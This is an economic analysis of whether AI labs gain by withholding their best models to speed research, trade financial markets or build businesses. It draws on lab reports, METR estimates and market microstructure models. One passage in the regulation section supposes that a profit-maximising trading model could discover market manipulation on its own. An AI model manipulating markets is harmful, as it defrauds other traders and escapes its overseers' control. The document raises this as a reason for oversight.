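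Most of the direct evidence comes from the labs. Anthropic says that the amount of code each contributor added per day to its shared software was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calculated what this implies for researchers' output, assuming that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not speed up anything else. Under a standard economic model of how two kinds of work combine, a researcher's output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.83. The multiplier stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether extra code is a fairly good or a fairly poor substitute for the researcher's other work. If AI speeds up careful code less than routine code, the multiplier falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

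But writing eight times as much code doesn't mean producing eight times as much useful code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, which he admits is shaky, and finds that adjusting for it would cut the researcher speed-up to between 1.84 and 2.08. Staff may also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page made at METR for watching an agent work. Some people may also enjoy programming with AI and do more of it than the research needs.

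With compute held fixed, Greenblatt's exponent converts these estimates into research speed-ups. The last column is a generous upper bound because it assumes that rivals get no help from AI and that research doesn't get harder.

| Assumption about Anthropic's code | Researcher speed-up | Research speed-up | Months added to a lead in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the extra code is as useful as the old | 2.83 | 1.77 | 9.2 |
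| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 7.9 |
| AI needs 1.83 times as much code for the same job | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.40 to 1.50 | 4.8 to 6.0 |

The calculation is Kwa's own opinion. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. His figures are still consistent with what Anthropic says about its overall pace. In April 2026 the company said the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its rate of progress, with the gains concentrated in engineering and less in research judgement. In August it said that research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In September it described the ability of its new model, Claude Fable 5.1, to speed up its research as "in line with current trends", and said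 that METR's outside testing supported this.

Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a March 2026 survey, the median respondent said AI had multiplied their output by four. But people are poor judges of this. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models and their users have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is a good reason to discount surveys. METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, one of the company's regular assessments of its models' dangers. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers.

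A newer test relies less on opinion. CoBench takes problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved and measures how often a model can find the root cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which lowers that model's score and makes comparisons with it less certain. Finding the cause of a known problem is also easier than deciding which problem to work on.

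OpenAI's September report covers more of the daily work. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked, but by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human labour. However, an hour of agent time is not worth an hour of a researcher's time. Experiments per researcher running them were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI cautions that it cannot attribute the increase to agents alone because its compute also grew a lot over that time.

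OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers gave to agents, leaving out those with no clear outcome. The success rate generally rose from January to July for both easy and hard tasks. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and planning what to research still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

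Both labs' figures suggest a speed-up of more than 1x and probably less than 2x in the summer of 2026. They are weaker evidence about the lead, because each firm compares itself with its own past, not with the other firm.

### What withholding would add

A lab can speed up its research while still selling access. Anthropic and OpenAI made all of these gains while serving millions of customers. The research benefit of keeping a model private is therefore only the extra speed gained by not selling access.

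Giving researchers the model costs a lab little compared with its sales. The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000. If each of the 500 people at the example lab who know its best model used $7,000 a day for 250 working days, the lab would give up $875m of sales a year, about 2% of its total, which it could afford while still serving everybody else.

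The tens of millions of AI researchers that Stix and colleagues imagine would cost far more. At $600 a day each, ten million of them would use about $2.2tn of AI a year at customers' prices. Serving costs Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and at that rate the chips alone would cost over $300bn a year, compared with the example lab's whole compute bill of $20bn. Prices will fall, but until they fall a long way, a lab needs much more compute to get the benefit, and most labs pay for compute partly with sales.

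The more important gain from withholding is compute for experiments. If the example lab stopped selling and moved the half of its compute that serves customers to research, its research compute would double. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast, raising the lab's speed-up from 1.3 to 1.78. After a year its lead would be 15.3 months, compared with 9.6 if it had kept selling. The extra 5.7 months would cost $40bn in lost sales, or about $7bn a month. Anthropic would gain less, since the compute it uses for customers would add at most 40% to the rest, making research at most about 16% faster.

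A lab could probably put the extra chips to use. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing time that Astra-class models used in one kind of training fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers ran other models on the freed chips, which replaced about 85% of the lost computing time. They had other experiments waiting, but those may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

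The private lab's advantage shrinks as compute grows. Next year the example lab's compute bill rises to $40bn. If it keeps selling and still uses half for research, it will have $20bn of research compute, the same as a lab that stopped selling and kept its bill at $20bn. The year after that, the selling lab has $30bn for research, and the private lab's research goes about 17% slower than the selling lab's. The private lab could buy more compute out of its $100bn in cash, but it isn't replacing the money it spends. If its rivals' compute triples every year, as Kwa says it does now, a one-off doubling is worth less than eight months of their growth.

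Withholding the model also stops rivals from using it to speed up their own research. This could matter where a large customer is also a rival, as Meta and Microsoft are for Anthropic. But a rival that can't buy the best model will buy or build the next best, so it loses only the difference between the two. The lab, meanwhile, loses its customers' help in improving the model. Stix and colleagues note that publicly released models usually go through more testing and benefit from a wider range of user feedback.

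Delaying release gives a lab most of this benefit at a lower cost. The example lab forgoes a $4bn premium, and in return its researchers have the newest model for six months while its rivals do not. The lab gets no extra compute, but it keeps the sales that pay for next year's compute.

### Models that labs kept

Labs have kept models for internal use before. According to Stix and colleagues, an Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. Models then could do little AI research, so *s* was close to 1 and the lead didn't grow. OpenAI reached the public first, and in 2025 its revenue was almost three times Anthropic's. The companies differ in many other ways, but Anthropic's months of private lead brought it no cash.

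The best-known claim that a lab used a withheld model to build a better product concerns Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had planned as the largest of its 3.5 series. In December 2024 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, claimed that Anthropic had finished training the model but, instead of releasing it, used it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that any larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet.

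Whatever happened in that case, the reasoning behind the claim is sound. A very large model costs more to run per answer, and customers may not pay the difference. If they won't, the lab profits from the large model only by distilling it into a smaller one and selling that. This reasoning supports holding back some models, but not relying on internal use alone.

Anthropic's Model 2, described in the company's August 2026 risk report, is a more recent and better documented case. Anthropic "heavily" uses both Model 2 and Mythos 5 for coding, for agents that work on longer tasks and for producing training data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory models that it routinely trains and evaluates but does not intend to release.

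Model 2 doesn't seem to be far ahead. Anthropic calls it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index of general ability it scores only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, a gain thezvi puts at about a month of progress. On CoBench it gained much more, 12.5 percentage points. One explanation is that Anthropic built Model 2 for research and left out much of the training a product would need.

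The reason for keeping the model internal is less clear. The Spanish technology site Xataka reported that Anthropic considers it too powerful to release, but Anthropic didn't give that reason in its statement to Axios. Mowshowitz suggests that the model might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too helpful to rivals. Keeping it internal also saved some work, as Xataka reports that Anthropic didn't run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it had no plans to release it.

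The case shows that a lab can find a model worth training for its own researchers alone. It isn't evidence for full internal use, because Anthropic kept selling its other models throughout and used Model 2 to improve the products it sells. If Model 2 is only a month or so ahead in general ability, Anthropic gave up very little revenue by keeping it internal.

A few firms intend to release nothing until they reach their goal. Safe Superintelligence, a lab that Stix and colleagues mention, says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The firm has no sales to lose, so its *S* is zero and the test is much easier to pass than it would be for Anthropic or OpenAI.

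### A better model but no cash

The main objection is that research produces a better model but no money. In the terms of the test, *P* is zero, so the claim fails unless the lab does something else with the model.

Supporters reply that a large enough lead changes every other estimate. A lab 18 months ahead could charge customers more, trade for longer before rivals copied its methods, or have time to build a business that takes a year to set up. Research would be an investment that pays off through these other uses. This reply is reasonable, but it means that research speed alone can't make private use profitable.

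Stix and colleagues go further and argue that the first lab to reach human-level AI might win the whole market, so labs have little reason to release their best systems until one of them is clearly ahead. They cite an argument that a model is expensive to train but costs very little to run for each extra user, which lets the leader serve a huge market cheaply. That argument assumes that the leader sells access. It may justify holding a model back until the lab is far enough ahead, but not permanently.

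Anthropic's risk report describes a more extreme possibility, which is the company's main worry about automated research. AI could improve AI so quickly that one year brings progress equivalent to multiplying research resources by between a thousand and ten billion. The first lab to get there would have a lead that no rival could close by ordinary means, and comparing that lead with a year's sales would make little sense. Anthropic regards a doubling of its pace as an early warning, and says its pace has not yet doubled. A lab that gave up its sales now would be betting that the jump comes before its money runs out, and that it wouldn't have got there just as soon by selling.

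Without such a jump, the example lab would struggle to recover its losses. Suppose it sells nothing for a year and then returns to the market 15.3 months ahead, compared with 9.6 months if it had kept selling. If customers will still pay a fifth more for the newest model, the additional 5.7 months are worth $3.8bn, less than a tenth of the $40bn it gave up. To recover the full $40bn, the lab would have to spend all 15.3 months of its lead charging about 90% more than customers pay now. It would also have to win back the customers who had spent the year using a competitor's model.

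## Trading financial markets with the model

A firm can make money from a better model more directly through trading than through research, because a trader can buy a share and sell it again within seconds, without a factory or sales force. Ethan Mollick's prediction of a secret trading lab is based on this speed. But a trader needs an edge, meaning information or skill that other traders lack, and every market limits how much one trader can earn from it.

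### Where an edge could come from

Reading speed is the most obvious source of trading profit. Prices move on earnings reports and news announcements, and a model can read a long filing in seconds. If the model notices that a company has changed how it counts sales, the model's owner can sell the shares before slower readers reach that page. Trading firms already use language models for this work, so a lab would gain only from its private model's advantage over the best one on sale.

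A model might also forecast better by combining thousands of weak clues, such as shipping records, job adverts and the tone of executives' remarks. This edge can last for days, but it is small because most of a share's daily price movement comes from news that nobody had in advance.

Market makers instead profit by continuously offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Their main risk is trading with someone who knows more than they do. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) describes the standard model of this problem, which Glosten and Milgrom published in 1985.

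Suppose a share is worth either $110 or $90 with equal probability, and one order in ten comes from someone who knows which. The other nine are random. A share that someone wants to buy is then worth $101 on average, and one that someone wants to sell is worth $99. A market maker that quotes exactly those prices breaks even, because its gains from uninformed traders offset its losses to informed ones. A market maker that quotes $99.50 and $100.50 loses an average of 50 cents a share.

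A good model could help a market maker guess which orders come from informed traders. It could also quote prices in markets too small to pay a person's salary. Suppose a market in Chile has $10,000 of trades a day, of which a market maker could keep 1%, or $100. If the model uses $20 of tokens a day, the lab keeps $80. A hundred such markets would earn it $2m a year. The example lab gives up $4bn by delaying a release for six months, and it would need 400,000 such markets to recover that amount in that time.

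A lab also has foreknowledge of its own inventions. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, used the example of Eli Whitney, who patented his cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to stop people copying it, but largely failed. Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney could also have made money by trading cotton, the land that grew it and stakes in the firms that stored and shipped it, because he knew before anyone else that the gin would affect their value.

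Hirshleifer also calculated the value of such knowledge in a simple market for claims on a future corn harvest. A trader with claims worth 200 units privately learns that the harvest will be good. He sells everything else, pays 0.3 each for claims that pay out only after a good harvest, and sells them at 0.5 once the news is out, ending up with 333 units. If he instead learns that the harvest will be bad, he ends up with 500. Other traders lose what he gains, and he has a strong incentive to publish the news as soon as he has bought.

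This edge therefore suits delayed release better than full internal use. IBM's shares fell sharply in February 2026 after Anthropic showed interest in converting old COBOL programs, which many banks still use. A lab that had bet against IBM beforehand would have profited, but only because the news came out. A lab that never released or announced anything would have to wait for its private work to affect prices.

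### How much a single trader can earn

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the standard estimate of what private information is worth. Its model has three kinds of trader. One informed trader knows what an asset will be worth at the end of the day. Uninformed traders buy and sell at random, for instance because they need cash. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price at the asset's expected value given that total.

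Because market makers can't tell who is behind the orders, they raise the price a little whenever buyers outnumber sellers. The informed trader's own buying therefore makes his later purchases dearer. In the model's equilibrium, half of his information gets into the price, and his expected profit is

½ × *σ*ᵤ × *σ*ᵥ,

where *σ*ᵤ is the standard deviation of the uninformed traders' net orders (how far their buying and selling typically fail to cancel out) and *σ*ᵥ is the standard deviation of the asset's value (how far the value typically moves).

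Suppose a share typically moves 2% in a day and uninformed traders' net orders are typically $50m. A trader who knows that the share will rise 2% does best by buying $50m of it. His orders push the price up 1% on average, and he earns the other 1%, or $500,000. If he buys $25m, he pushes the price up 0.5% and earns $375,000. If he buys $100m, he pushes the price up the full 2% and earns nothing. The $500,000 maximum is the share's trading capacity, and a better forecast cannot raise it.

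Perfect knowledge of the next day's prices for 1,000 such shares would earn $125bn over a year of 250 trading days. The inputs are assumptions, since nobody can directly observe which orders are uninformed. The profit is proportional to each input, so it would halve if uninformed orders were half as large. Trading bonds, currencies and commodities would add to the total.

No model will predict prices perfectly. *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly* (Dridi and Germain, 2000) extends Kyle's result to a trader whose information contains errors. In its formula, profit is proportional to the correlation between the trader's signal and the asset's true value. A signal with a correlation of 0.1 would earn $12.5bn a year, a tenth of the profit from perfect information. It would predict the direction of the day's move correctly about 53% of the time and explain 1% of the variance in returns.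 A signal with a correlation of 0.01 would earn $1.25bn a year and predict the direction correctly 50.3% of the time.

Market makers in Kyle's model know how good the informed trader's information is and set prices accordingly. They wouldn't know this about a lab with a secret model, so the lab could earn more. If they expected a correlation of 0.05 and the lab had 0.1, they would react to its orders only half as strongly as if they knew the true figure. The lab could then trade twice as much and earn $25bn a year. But the typical daily imbalance in orders would be more than 50% larger than market makers expected, and they would be losing money every day. They would soon adjust, even without learning who was trading.

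### Positions, costs and rivals' forecasts

The $12.5bn estimate already allows for the effect of the lab's buying on prices, but it excludes fees, the cost of borrowing shares to bet against them, and the cost of closing each position. These costs matter a great deal when the signal is weak. In Dridi and Germain's model, a trader with a poor signal places orders as large on average as a trader with perfect knowledge, because market makers respond less to the poorly informed trader's orders. The lab would take an average position of $40m in each company's shares, or $40bn in total every day, to make an average profit of $50m, or 0.125% of the money at risk.

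If entering and leaving a position costs 0.05% of its value, the lab pays $20m a day, or $5bn a year, and its annual profit falls from $12.5bn to $7.5bn. With a correlation of 0.01, the daily profit before costs is only $5m, so the lab would lose money unless it traded only on its strongest signals.

A correlation of 0.1 across 1,000 shares would also be extraordinary. If the shares moved independently, the lab's profit would average $50m a day with a standard deviation of about $32m, and it would lose money on about one day in 18. Real shares often move together, and the lab's forecasting errors would too, so its losing days would be more frequent and much larger. It would probably have to hold smaller positions than Kyle's trader, who is indifferent to risk.

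The uninformed traders can also leave. Vives cites a 2004 model by Dow in which they trade less when they expect a wide gap between buying and selling prices. A lab that took billions from them every year would widen that gap and might shrink the trading it profits from.

Even a short lead can be worth a lot in trading, if the lab's forecasts are really better and rivals lack the improvement. Suppose trading firms already have forecasts with a correlation of 0.10 with the price move, and competition has pushed everything they know into the price. The lab's private model captures all of that and a little more, for a correlation of 0.11. The lab can profit only from the new part, whose correlation with the price move is √(0.11² − 0.10²), or about 0.046. It would earn $5.7bn a year from this before costs, nearly half of what it would earn with a correlation of 0.1 and no rivals.

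### Sharing the edge

Kyle's framework can test the argument that an edge loses its value once others have it. If *N* traders have exactly the same information and trade once, Dridi and Germain give their total profit as

*σ*ᵤ × *σ*ᵥ × √*N* / (*N* + 1).

With one trader, this equals the one-half in Kyle's model. With two, the total falls by only 6%, so each trader earns less than half of what one would have earned alone. The earlier example of two exchanges, in which a second firm halved the total profit, therefore overstated how much a second firm would reduce the total in a market like this one.

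The result changes when each trader's information has its own independent errors. The traders then know different things, and when their signals are weak, total profit rises as more traders join. The table shows both cases for signals with a correlation of 0.1.

| Traders | Same forecast: total | Same forecast: each | Independent errors: total | Independent errors: each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.5bn | $12.5bn | $12.5bn | $12.5bn |
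| 2 | $11.8bn | $5.9bn | $17.6bn | $8.8bn |
| 4 | $10.0bn | $2.5bn | $24.6bn | $6.2bn |
| 10 | $7.2bn | $0.7bn | $37.8bn | $3.8bn |
| 100 | $2.5bn | $0.02bn | $83.6bn | $0.8bn |

Funds that buy access to the same model are closer to the first case. They can give it different data and instructions, but they will all share the errors that come from the model itself. Rival labs' models are closer to the second case, if they really differ.

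Trading repeatedly on an edge is much harder when another trader shares it. A trader who is alone can buy a little at a time, hiding his orders among uninformed ones, so that the price rises slowly. In Kyle's model, trading gradually doubles his profit compared with trading once, in the limit of continuous trading. Two traders with the same information can't wait, because each would take now whatever the other left for later. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) shows that such traders reveal most of their information very quickly, and all of it immediately as the time between trades approaches zero.

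Solving their model for two traders gives a sense of the speed. The rows differ only in the number of trading rounds, and the uninformed traders' orders over the whole day are the same size in each.

| Rounds of trading in a day | One trader | Two traders in total | Two traders' total as a share of one trader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.5bn | $11.8bn | 94% |
| 4 | $18.3bn | $15.6bn | 85% |
| 10 | $21.1bn | $13.7bn | 65% |
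| 100 | $24.3bn | $4.6bn | 19% |

Shares in large companies change hands thousands of times a day, so the bottom row is the most realistic. The claim that sharing an edge destroys its value is nearly right when traders have identical information. A lab that sold the same forecasts to two competing funds would earn much less than one that kept them for its own trading or sold them to a single fund, even if it collected nine-tenths of the two funds' profits.

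Traders with different information behave more cautiously. Vives describes simulations by Foster and Viswanathan in which each trader holds back, hoping the others will trade first and reveal what they know. Prices then absorb the information more slowly. So a lab doesn't need to be the only firm with a good trading model, as long as its rivals' models make different mistakes.

Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994) found in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information* that even an informed trader with no competitors uses up an edge quickly if he dislikes risk. In another model that Vives discusses, a trader who keeps receiving new information also trades quickly, because old information goes stale. Both reasons to trade quickly apply to a lab with a six-month lead.

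The same arithmetic applies to a lab that knows its next release will cut a company's share price by about 10% and has 20 trading days to bet against the company. Over that time, uninformed orders typically add up to a net $224m in either direction ($50m × √20). A lone, patient trader would earn a tenth of that, or about $22m. For a giant company with ten times as much trading, the profit would be $224m. The example lab would need about 18 such companies to make $4bn, and few releases will move that many giant companies' share prices by 10%.

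### What trading firms earn

Trading firms have recently earned more than ever. Jane Street, an American firm that trades with its own money, made a record $39.6bn in net trading revenue in 2025, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). Citadel Securities, a major competitor, made $12.2bn, up from $9.7bn in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, Jane Street made $16.1bn, more than double what it made in the same quarter of 2025. Citadel Securities made $4.3bn and Hudson River Trading $6.4bn, according to Bloomberg figures in DAS INVESTMENT's *Citadel Securities verdient 4,3 Milliarden Dollar in drei Monaten* (2026).

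Jane Street's revenue in 2025 was almost exactly the $40bn that the example lab takes in from customers. To replace those sales with trading revenue, the lab would have to match one of the most successful trading firms in the world. It would also have to keep more of the revenue as profit, because trading has its own costs. The Business Times' *Citadel Securities nets record US$12 billion trading haul* (2026) reports that Citadel Securities kept about $5.4bn of its $12.2bn as profit. The firm spent $3.5bn on pay in the first 11 months of the year and ended it with $21.8bn of trading capital. The Citadel figures come from unnamed people familiar with the results.

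These revenues are a poor measure of what better forecasts are worth, because much of the money comes from market making. Citadel Securities handles more than a third of all share trades by American private investors. Most of these investors are uninformed traders in the sense of Kyle's model, and the firm earns from them because brokers send it their orders. Broker relationships, exchange connections and licences are what Teece calls complementary assets, and a lab can't get them by training a better model.

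Trading income also depends on market conditions. Both outlets attribute the firms' profits partly to turbulence, including sudden changes in tariff policy that forced investors to adjust their holdings. If a lab's six-month lead fell in a quiet period, it would earn less than these figures suggest.

The example lab's six-month results, under different assumptions, look like this.

| Assumption | Profit over six months |
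|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.1, no costs | $6.25bn |
| Correlation of 0.1, costs of 0.05% per position | $3.75bn |
| As profitable as Citadel Securities in 2025 | $2.7bn |
| Correlation of 0.01, no costs | $0.6bn |

Only the first line exceeds the $4bn the lab would forgo by delaying the release of its newest model, and none comes near the $20bn it would forgo by selling nothing. All four assume the lab starts trading at full scale on the first day. Supporters of private use who have industry experience think a lab could build a profitable trading arm in under a year and earn $1bn or more from it. That is a reasonable guess, since AI labs employ many former traders. But most of the example lab's lead could be over before the trading arm was ready.

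A lab could save that time by giving one established trading firm exclusive use of the model in return for a share of the profits. The firm would bring the capital, licences and connections, and as the only licensee it would not have to race anyone with the same forecasts. Hirshleifer noted that foreknowledge is hard to sell because anyone can claim to have it, but a lab could address this by letting the firm try the model for a few weeks. However, this arrangement is a form of selling access, so it weakens the case for full internal use.

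Trading needs far less compute than serving customers. If the model wrote a million tokens of analysis on each of 1,000 shares every trading day, that would cost $20,000 a day at the price of Opus 5.5, or $5m a year. Training a specialised model would cost more, but the lab would not need to cut off its customers to free up chips. It could keep selling its older models to everyone. It could even sell the newest one with trading questions blocked, much as Anthropic blocks risky biology questions in Fable 5, and lose only the revenue that model would have earned from financial customers.

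### Testing a model as a trader

A lab deciding whether to trade would first test its model on past prices, a method called backtesting. Language models are unusually hard to test this way because their training data may include the outcome. Text collected up to the end of 2025, for example, includes articles on which shares rose in 2024 and why. If a tester gives a model trained on that text a 2024 earnings report and asks how the share price will move next, the model's answer may come from those articles.

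A small amount of this data leakage is enough to make test results misleading. Suppose a model has no skill but remembers the price move in one case out of ten and guesses at random in the rest. Its forecasts will have a correlation of 0.1 with actual returns, which would earn $12.5bn a year in the calculation above, but it would earn nothing in live trading. Removing company names and dates from the documents helps only partly, since a model may recognise a company from its figures. A test without leakage uses only events after the model's training data ends, and a new model has few such events to test on.

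Live trials avoid the problem but need many trades to separate skill from luck. As a rule, a signal's average result can be distinguished from chance once its correlation with returns, multiplied by the square root of the number of independent bets, reaches about two. That takes 400 bets at a correlation of 0.1 and 40,000 at 0.01. A model that picks ten shares a day for a month makes about 200 bets, many of them on the same underlying event. If the trial includes several models, one of them is likely to do well by luck.

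Small trials also don't measure trading capacity. A model can turn $10,000 into $12,000 without moving the price because its orders are so small, but the same strategy with $10bn might push prices so far that no profit is left. Simulated trades have this weakness at any size, because a simulated order doesn't move the price unless the tester adds a rule for it. A test that used Kyle's rule for price impact and subtracted realistic costs would be much more informative than a raw return.

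Traders who use current models mostly use them to build software and analyse documents, and do not let them trade on their own. In market making, a single bad quote is costly because the best-informed traders find it first. A model that quotes sensibly 99 times out of 100 can still lose money if the hundredth quote is far enough from the fair price.

### Two funds with AI expertise

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses computer models to choose its trades, is the clearest case of one owner having both a trading business and a leading AI lab. It founded the lab, DeepSeek, in 2023 and funded it. DeepSeek then published the parameters of its main models for anyone to download, including High-Flyer's competitors. The fund may use undisclosed private models, but if the general-purpose models had given it a valuable trading edge, giving them away would have been an expensive mistake. High-Flyer's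 trading profits paid for the AI research, which is the reverse of a lab using its models to earn trading profits.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs a hedge fund called Situational Awareness, which invests based on his views about the future of AI. This resembles Hirshleifer's idea of an inventor who speculates on the effects of an invention, although Aschenbrenner had left the lab and had no private model to release. The fund lost heavily in July 2026. According to a CNBC headline listed by Big Technology, it "blew up in a mostly chill market". If the market was calm, the losses probably came from the fund's own bets rather than a general crash.

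Hirshleifer predicted this kind of trouble. Whitney could not have been sure that his gin would make cotton cheaper, because many other things affect its price, and he had no way to insure against all of them. Someone who correctly expects AI to improve can still lose money if the improvement is already in the price, or if it arrives after he has had to sell. One fund's bad month is weak evidence about a lab that trades 1,000 different stocks a day, but it is more relevant to a lab that plans a few large bets on the consequences of its own work.

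### What regulators would see and forbid

A lab could hide a trading operation from the public for some time, but not from its brokers or from regulators. Brokers must know who their customers are and must check orders against risk limits before sending them to an American exchange. Anyone who trades $20m of American shares in a day has to register as a large trader with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The example lab would trade 2,000 times that much. The SEC keeps these registrations confidential, so competitors would not learn of the operation from them.

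Public filings would reveal only part of a lab's trading. A firm that manages more than $100m of American shares must list its holdings every quarter, but the list leaves out short positions and anything the firm bought and sold between reporting dates. It would therefore show little of a strategy that closes its positions within days. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a company must report it within days, so a lab that bet heavily on one small firm could have to disclose its stake.

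Forced disclosure reduces an informed trader's profit. Vives describes Huddart, Hughes and Levine's version of Kyle's model, in which the trader must reveal each trade before the next round and so adds random trades to disguise his information. In that model, his profit for the whole day is the same however many rounds there are, so he gains nothing by spreading his trades out. With a correlation of 0.1, disclosure would cut the lab's profit from continuous trading from $25bn a year to $12.5bn. Ordinary outside traders don't have to disclose that quickly, but competitors can infer some of the same information from patterns in the flow of orders.

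American insider-trading law mainly forbids trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, such as one owed to a company's shareholders or to the source of the information. A lab that trades on its own analysis of public documents breaches no such duty. The same generally holds for a lab that bets on the effects of its own unreleased model. European rules are broader because they don't require a breach of duty. Under them, knowledge of an imminent release that will hurt a listed company could count as inside information.

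Selling access would create a legal risk that a purely private lab avoids. A lab's customers include companies that paste unpublished accounts into the model, and funds that ask it about trades they are planning. If the lab used any of this information for its own trading, it would break its contracts and probably commit fraud. Even a lab that kept the two businesses strictly apart would have to convince its customers of that, and some banks and funds might leave. If the example lab lost a tenth of its $40bn in annual sales this way, the loss would wipe out more than half of its $7.5bn trading profit after costs.

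The law also forbids manipulation, such as misleading others about demand by placing orders that a trader intends to cancel. A model trained only to maximise trading profit might discover such tactics by itself, because they work. The lab would be responsible for what its model did, so it would need to limit the model's tactics, record its orders and have staff who could stop it.

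## Building or buying businesses around the model

Trading profits stop growing once a lab's own orders move prices. Other industries leave more room for growth, and a lab could use its private model to write software, design drugs or run whole companies. It would need more than a good model to do this. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue that neither patents nor secrecy will keep competitors out of AI for long, and that lasting advantages come from complementary assets such as compute, private data and feedback from a large user base. They point out that competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine and Amazon's shop well.

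The table lists five ways to build a business on a private model.

| Way to earn | What the lab needs besides the model | Time to first cash |
|---|---|---|
| Sell its own software product | Engineers, customer support, a sales channel | Months |
| Set up a subsidiary in another industry | Specialists, laboratories or factories, licences | Two years or more in drugs |
| Buy an existing company | The purchase price, managers who know the trade | Immediate, but the lab pays first |
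| Create start-ups staffed by models | Compute, seed money, people for legal and physical tasks | Probably a year or more |
| Take a share of customers' discoveries | Contracts, and proof of what the model contributed | Years, if the discovery is a drug |

### Software

Labs can enter software fastest because they already have the engineers and the customers. Anthropic made Claude Code widely available in May 2025. By mid-July its annualised revenue (one month's sales times twelve) was more than $200m, or about $17m a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* reports that the annualised figure passed $1bn about half a year after release. In the second quarter of 2026 PitchBook put it at $2.5bn.

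If the rate rose steadily between those dates, Claude Code took in a little over $200m in its first six months. The example lab forgoes $4bn by holding back its newest model for six months, so a product as successful as Claude Code would recover about 5% of that before the lead ran out. The lead might be shorter than six months, since Epoch AI finds that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

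Claude Code is also poor evidence for withholding a model, because Anthropic sold the same models to Claude Code's competitors. Cursor, a rival programming tool, ran partly on Claude, and its annualised revenue rose tenfold to $500m between November 2024 and June 2025. That was more than Claude Code was making at the time, and Anthropic earned money from both. Anthropic later bought Bun, which makes free software for running JavaScript programs, to make Claude Code faster and less dependent on outside tools. Anthropic's advantage lay in the product and the team, which it could have had without keeping any model secret.

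### Drugs

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, according to *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025). Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, thinks new AI models could cut the time from 12 years to seven or eight. The table below divides 12 years into rough stages, with illustrative lengths, to show where the time could be saved.

| Stage | Length now | What a model can speed up | Length with a model |
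|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 4 years | Most of the design work | 2 years |
| Animal tests, manufacturing, permission for trials | 2 years | Planning and paperwork | 1.5 years |
| Human trials | 5 years | Planning, recruitment and data handling | 3.5 years |
| Regulator's review | 1 year | Very little | 1 year |

Even if a model designed a drug molecule in a day, eight years of development would remain. Doctors have to give the drug to patients and observe its effects, and a better model does not make a disease progress faster. A six-month lead covers a sixteenth of that time.

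The evidence for faster design is fairly good. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designs protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target in the body, at least as well as leading human experts. Divergence Labs, a food allergy company, got about 35,000 antibody designs from Claude in roughly a month, according to NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic*. Early tests found only a handful of promising ones. When designs can be produced this quickly, laboratory testing becomes the slow part.

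Claude can also speed up paperwork. Enveda, another drug developer, used it to check the manufacturing records that a company files before a trial, which took just under three hours instead of almost 26, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs*. Claude found every problem that human reviewers had flagged and seven they had missed. It also took four hours to draft a regulatory document that normally takes about three months. These examples come from Anthropic's announcements about its own partners, so they are probably among its best results.

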